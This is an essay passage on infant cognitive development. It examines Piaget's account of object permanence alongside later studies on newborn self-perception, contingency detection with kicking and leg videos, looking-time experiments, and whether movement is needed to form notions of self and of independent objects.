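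Piaget thinks the notions of self and of independent objects develop together, because intelligence "begins neither with knowledge of the self nor of things as such" but with their interaction. Young babies mostly fit things into what they can already do, for example by sucking whatever touches their lips. They also adjust to things, but not yet deliberately. Later they explore new things for their own sake and use several skills on the same thing. When a child can see, grasp and shake a rattle, the rattle no longer seems to be part of any one of these actions, and the child begins to distinguish its actions from the objects it acts on.

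### Looking for what has disappeared

Piaget's main evidence is what children do when things disappear. New Learning Online's *Piaget's Stages of Child Development* quotes his definition of a "permanent object" as one that "continues to exist outside of the perceptual field", which is close to what Hume called continued existence. *Le développement de la notion d'objet*, the first chapter of the French original, describes six stages that Piaget worked out by watching his own children, Jacqueline, Lucienne and Laurent.

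| Stage | Approximate age | What the child does when something disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Up to about 4 months | Keeps looking at the place where it vanished, or repeats its last movement |
| 3 | 4 to 9 months | Looks down after a falling toy and gropes for a dropped one, but does not lift a cover |
| 4 | From about 9 months | Lifts the cover, but may look in an earlier hiding place |
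| 5 | 12 to 18 months | Looks in the last place it saw the toy go |
| 6 | From 16 to 18 months | Can find a toy even if it did not see someone move it |

When Jacqueline was nine months old, Piaget put an eraser on her lap and held his hand in front of it just as she was about to take it. She drew back as if the eraser no longer existed. He repeated this about ten times, and whenever her finger was already touching the eraser, she kept trying until she had it.

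At seven months, Laurent was waving a cigarette box when he dropped it out of sight. He looked at his hand for a long time, waved it again although it was empty, and looked at it once more. Piaget thought Laurent was trying to bring the box back. In his view, a vanished object is "available" to a child of this age as a spirit is to a magician. It may return if the child does the right thing, but for the child it has no location until then.

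Piaget rejects the explanation that the children knew the things still existed but were too clumsy to look for them. He argues that they would then have started searching as soon as they could grasp what they saw, at three to six months, and not at nine or ten. Laurent could also easily find a dropped object if it was touching his cheek.

Piaget's explanation uses Poincaré's distinction between changes of position and changes of state. Children who do not yet think of themselves as located in space can't tell which changes in their view come from their own movements, so they can't distinguish a toy that has moved from one that no longer exists. On this account, believing in permanent objects requires some notion of oneself as one thing among others.

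Even children who lift covers to find hidden toys make a mistake when the hiding place changes. If an experimenter hides a toy in one place, lets the child find it, and then hides it in a second place while the child watches, the child often searches the first place. Johnson (2020), in *Object Concept*, reports hundreds of replications with children aged 8 to 12 months. Piaget thought that these children still treat the toy as part of the act of finding it. One of his daughters, at 15 months, saw him in the garden but pointed to his office window when someone asked her where papa was.

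Other psychologists explain the mistake without referring to what children believe about objects. Adele Diamond argues that children have trouble keeping the new hiding place in mind and stopping themselves from repeating a reach. Linda Smith and colleagues found that children make the same mistake even when no toy is hidden. A false belief about where the toy is can't easily explain this, which suggests that the mistake has more to do with habits of reaching.

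### A touch on the cheek

In *Self-Unity as Ground Zero of Learning and Development*, Rochat (2019) rejects Piaget's starting point and argues that babies are born with a sense of their own body as a single thing, distinct from other things, and that they could not learn as quickly as they do without this sense.

The best-known evidence comes from the rooting reflex, in which a baby turns, mouth open, towards a touch on its cheek. Rochat and Hespos (1997), in *Differential rooting response by neonates*, compared babies' responses to touching their own cheek and to being touched there by an experimenter's finger. Five newborns rooted more to the experimenter's finger, which would make sense if they could tell that the other touch was their own. But 11 four-week-old babies rooted more to their own touch. Rochat and Hespos attribute the reversal to learning and to new goals in the older babies.

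More recently, Touraton et al. (2026), in *The Emergence of Self-Awareness in Preterm Infants*, found a difference in the same direction as the four-week-olds showed. They filmed 27 babies born early, at 30.5 weeks of pregnancy on average, and sorted their reactions into four types. The only type that differed was opening the mouth or putting out the tongue without turning the head, which made up 35.7% of reactions to the baby's own hand and 24.9% of reactions to an outside touch. Touraton et al. interpret this as an early ability to distinguish self from non-self.

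A difference in either direction shows that babies respond differently to the two touches, but not that they recognise one as their own. A baby who touches its own cheek also feels the touch in its hand, so it needs no information about its motor commands to respond differently. In the preterm study, the self-touch was "facilitated", which presumably means that an adult helped bring the hand to the face. If so, the babies were reacting to contact between two parts of their body, whoever caused it. Adults also feel a touch as weaker mainly when one part of the body touches another.

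Rochat describes another study, in which the babies did not need to move. An experimenter stroked the cheeks of newborns aged 12 to 100 hours with a brush while they watched a screen showing two infants' faces, each also being stroked with a brush. The newborns preferred the face whose strokes matched the ones they felt, but not when the faces were upside down. Like the rubber hand illusion in adults, this is evidence about the sense of ownership, and a baby that had never moved might show the same preference.

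Newborns also adjust their posture when a pattern moves at the edge of their vision, which Rochat takes as a sign that they feel themselves moving. But the drone fly in its striped cylinder turned with the stripes, and nobody concludes from this that flies have a self. Rochat's claim is easier to accept if it refers to a modest kind of self. Rochat and Striano (2000) quote J. J. Gibson's view that "one perceives the environment and coperceives oneself", and point out that this view implies a sense of self in any animal that acts flexibly.

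### Legs on a screen

By five months, babies can match what they feel their legs doing with what they see. In the first experiment in *Detection of Intermodal Proprioceptive-Visual Contingency as a Potential Basis of Self-Perception* (Bahrick and Watson, 1985), 20 babies sat in front of two televisions for four minutes. One showed the baby's own legs live, and the other showed a recording of another baby's legs. All the babies wore yellow booties. On average, they spent 65% of their looking time on the other baby's legs.

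The babies could see their own legs and might have compared them with the screens. In the second experiment, a large bib hid their legs, and a new group of 20 still looked at the other baby 66% of the time. The babies might also have recognised their own clothes or the shape of their legs. In the third experiment, both screens showed the baby's own legs, one live and one recorded a few minutes earlier. The babies looked at the recording 69% of the time, and 18 of the 20 preferred it.

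Bahrick and Watson think babies may find the live picture dull because it repeats what they already feel. They suggest that a baby takes a perfect match as a sign of itself and an imperfect one as a sign that something else is involved. When a baby knocks over a toy or smiles at its mother, it only partly controls how the toy falls or how she responds. O'Regan's account of why things seem real also depends on this partial control. But Bahrick and Watson say that their results can't show whether a baby takes the matching legs to be its own or merely notices the match.

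The results also don't show whether the match depends on acting. Bahrick and Watson include information about outgoing commands in what they call proprioception, so their babies could have used either the commands or the feeling in their legs. To separate the two, someone else would have to move the babies' legs. Rochat cites a study in which five-month-olds preferred to watch a character that moved out of time with their own heartbeat. Since babies don't make their hearts beat on purpose, this suggests that commands are not always necessary.

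Bahrick and Watson found that 29 three-month-old babies had no overall preference between their own legs and another baby's, looking at the other baby's 47% of the time. But 14 of them spent less than 40% of their time on the other baby's legs, 12 spent more than 60%, and only three fell in between. They may have been at an age when interest shifts from oneself to others, or each baby may have been looking mostly at a favourite side.

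### A mobile tied to a foot

Three-month-olds can learn that they control something outside their body. Researchers have known for half a century that many babies kick more when a ribbon connects their foot to a mobile above the cot. The usual explanation was that the moving mobile rewards kicking. Sloan, Jones and Kelso (2023), in *Meaning from movement and stillness*, measured the motion of the babies and the mobile a hundred times a second.

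The experiment had four phases and involved 16 babies aged three to four months. First a mobile stayed still. Then an experimenter made it turn, taking care not to time this to the baby's movements. Next, ribbons connected one of the baby's feet to a sensor, so that larger kicks made the mobile turn faster. Finally the ribbons were detached, and the mobile stopped.

Babies moved their feet 34% less in the second phase, when they saw the mobile turning, than before, which suggests that the sight of it did not make them kick. In their most active minute with the ribbons attached, the connected foot travelled about 10 metres, compared with 6 metres in the first minute. It kept moving at about the same speed after the researchers detached the ribbons, although there was no longer any reward. Sloan and colleagues think the babies expected the mobile to respond and were trying to make it do so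 again.

To find the moment of discovery, Sloan and colleagues calculated how fast each baby's foot was moving over one-minute windows and looked for the steepest rise. Among the babies whose activity rose substantially, the steepest rise came early for some, midway for some and late for others, and earlier rises were larger. One boy nearly doubled his rate of movement about 95 seconds after the researchers attached the ribbons. One girl was still speeding up gradually after six minutes. Under the usual standard, which counts only the total increase, both babies had learned the connection.

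The babies typically moved for about three seconds and then paused for about two. Whenever the mobile started to turn, the boy froze until it stopped. Sloan and colleagues argue that pauses are informative because a baby who never stopped kicking couldn't rule out that something else was turning the mobile.

Some made-up figures show how much a pause can be worth. Suppose the baby is choosing between two explanations. Either its kicks turn the mobile, or the mobile turns by itself 90% of the time. If the kicks are responsible, the mobile will turn during 95% of kicks and stay still during 95% of pauses. The evidence for the first explanation over the second is then

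one kick with the mobile turning: 0.95 : 0.90 ≈ 1.06 : 1

one pause with the mobile still: 0.95 : 0.10 = 9.5 : 1.

One pause gives a baby as much evidence as about 42 kicks would. It lets the baby compare acting with doing nothing, as reinforcement learning researchers do.

Sloan and colleagues describe babies' discovery that their kicks move a mobile as the emergence of "conscious agency". Their measurements show that babies learn this relation, sometimes suddenly, and behave as if they expect it to continue. But neurons in an electric fish also learn what follows a command, so such learning alone doesn't establish conscious agency. Sudden learning is better evidence of something like an insight, though not all the babies showed it.

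Piaget would probably say that babies who kicked after the ribbons came off were doing the same thing as Laurent when he waved his empty hand. He describes babies pulling cords attached to rattles above their cot, and he thought that to babies of this age the world seems to depend on what they do. A mobile that turns only when the baby kicks gives the baby no reason to think otherwise, so the experiment is better evidence about the sense of agency than about the notion of an independent world.

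### Watching a screen pass through a box

Piaget had children search for hidden objects to test whether they believed the objects still existed. Searching requires them to plan hand movements. Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five month old infants*, asked why he relied on searching when younger babies already do things that suggest a belief in hidden objects, such as looking away from something and then back at it. Piaget thought these babies were only repeating what they had just been doing.

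Baillargeon and colleagues needed a test that did not involve the hands. Five-month-olds saw a box on a table with a flat screen lying in front of it. The screen then swung up and back, hiding the box. It either stopped when it reached the box or kept going as if the box were not there. The babies looked longer when the screen kept going, and the researchers concluded that the babies expected the hidden box to be in the way.

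This directly challenges Piaget's idea of the infant as a magician. If babies thought of a vanished object as "available" but not located anywhere, they would have no reason to expect it to stop a screen. To find the second version surprising, they would have to think of the box as being behind the screen, at an age when Piaget's own children ignored anything he covered with a cloth.

But nobody can be sure why a baby looks longer at something. Johnson mentions the suggestion that babies found the screen in the second version more interesting simply because it moved further. In a later study, from 1987, Baillargeon showed some babies the same two movements without a box, and they did not look longer at the larger movement. This makes it less likely that movement alone explains the result, though critics have continued to dispute the method.

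The case for early belief in hidden objects also rests on other evidence. Johnson cites studies in which young babies reached in the dark for something they had seen before the lights went out, and in which recordings showed bursts of brain activity while an object was out of sight. The bursts may reflect short-term memory for the object, which is not the same as believing that it still exists. But a baby who reaches for an object in the dark is at least acting as if it still exists.

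Elizabeth Spelke and others argue that some knowledge of objects is innate. In a 1983 experiment, Philip Kellman and Spelke showed four-month-olds a rod moving back and forth behind a block that hid its middle, then showed them either a complete rod or two short pieces with a gap between them. The babies looked longer at the pieces, as if they had taken the rod to be whole. Babies who had seen a stationary rod showed no such preference.

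If the ability to see a partly hidden rod as whole were innate, newborns should have it, unless it takes time to mature. Alan Slater and colleagues repeated the experiment with babies less than three days old, who responded only to the parts they could see. Johnson found that two-month-olds can see the rod as whole if the block is narrow. Babies could therefore learn to do this in their first two months, although poor eyesight might also explain why newborns fail. Seeing a partly hidden rod as whole also requires less than believing that a box exists when one can't see it at all.

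### Whether looking is acting

If babies expect hidden objects to persist, and do so months before they can search for them, then the claim that they learn this by handling things is false. A defender of the thesis can still say that they learn it by looking. A baby who turns its eyes away from a cup and back again performs the kind of movement that Hume and Poincaré thought important. Even at one eye movement a second and eight waking hours a day, a four-month-old would have made more than three million eye movements.

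Piaget thought that the first hints of permanence came from such movements. At six months, Laurent followed a rattle with his eyes, lost sight of it, and turned his head to look for it half a metre further on. Piaget argued that Laurent was only continuing a movement he had begun, but thought that such movements helped build the notion of an object. The experiments with babies who watch screens and rods therefore conflict more with the ages he proposed than with his idea that the notion comes from action. Johnson, who doubts some of Piaget's interpretations, thinks later research supports his emphasis on the infant's own behaviour.

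Spontaneous movements appear about seven and a half weeks into pregnancy, according to *Dynamical systems model of development of the action differentiation in early infancy* (Fujihira and Taga, 2023). Rochat reports that in the last three months fetuses bring a hand to their mouth and open the mouth before the hand arrives. They cannot be guiding the hand by sight, so they seem to anticipate where it will go. Manneschi and colleagues, whose robot waved its arms like a young infant, suggest that a fetus may get an early indication of its own boundary because touching a part of the body that has nerves feels different from touching one that does not.

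This supports Mukhopadhyay's suggestion that infants may begin to form the two notions in the womb, and it means that newborns' abilities need not be innate. The support is stronger for the notion of the self than for that of the independent world. A fetus that pushes against the wall of the womb meets the kind of resistance Macmurray described, but it has few chances to leave a thing and come back to it.

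If every kick and glance counts as action, every baby has acted before being tested, so no early ability could show that action is unnecessary. To test whether action is necessary, researchers would have to compare babies who differ in how much they can move.

Children born with missing or malformed limbs offer one such comparison. In the 1960s the Canadian psychologist Thérèse Gouin Décarie studied children whose mothers had taken thalidomide during pregnancy, and found that their understanding of permanent objects was largely normal. This is evidence that babies can develop this understanding without ordinary use of their hands. It does not show whether they need to control where they look, because these children could move their eyes and heads.

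Babies with severe muscle weakness would provide a harder test, but those who struggle to look away can't take part in a study that measures how long they look. Researchers could instead record whether their brains show the same bursts of activity when an object goes out of sight. If the bursts appeared at the usual age, babies would need very little movement to keep track of hidden things. If the bursts came late, the cause might be the lack of movement, the illness, or seeing less while lying still. Seeing less is also one of the difficulties with the kittens that Held and Hein carried in baskets. Regularly carrying some of the babies around to see things from different sides could help separate these explanations.
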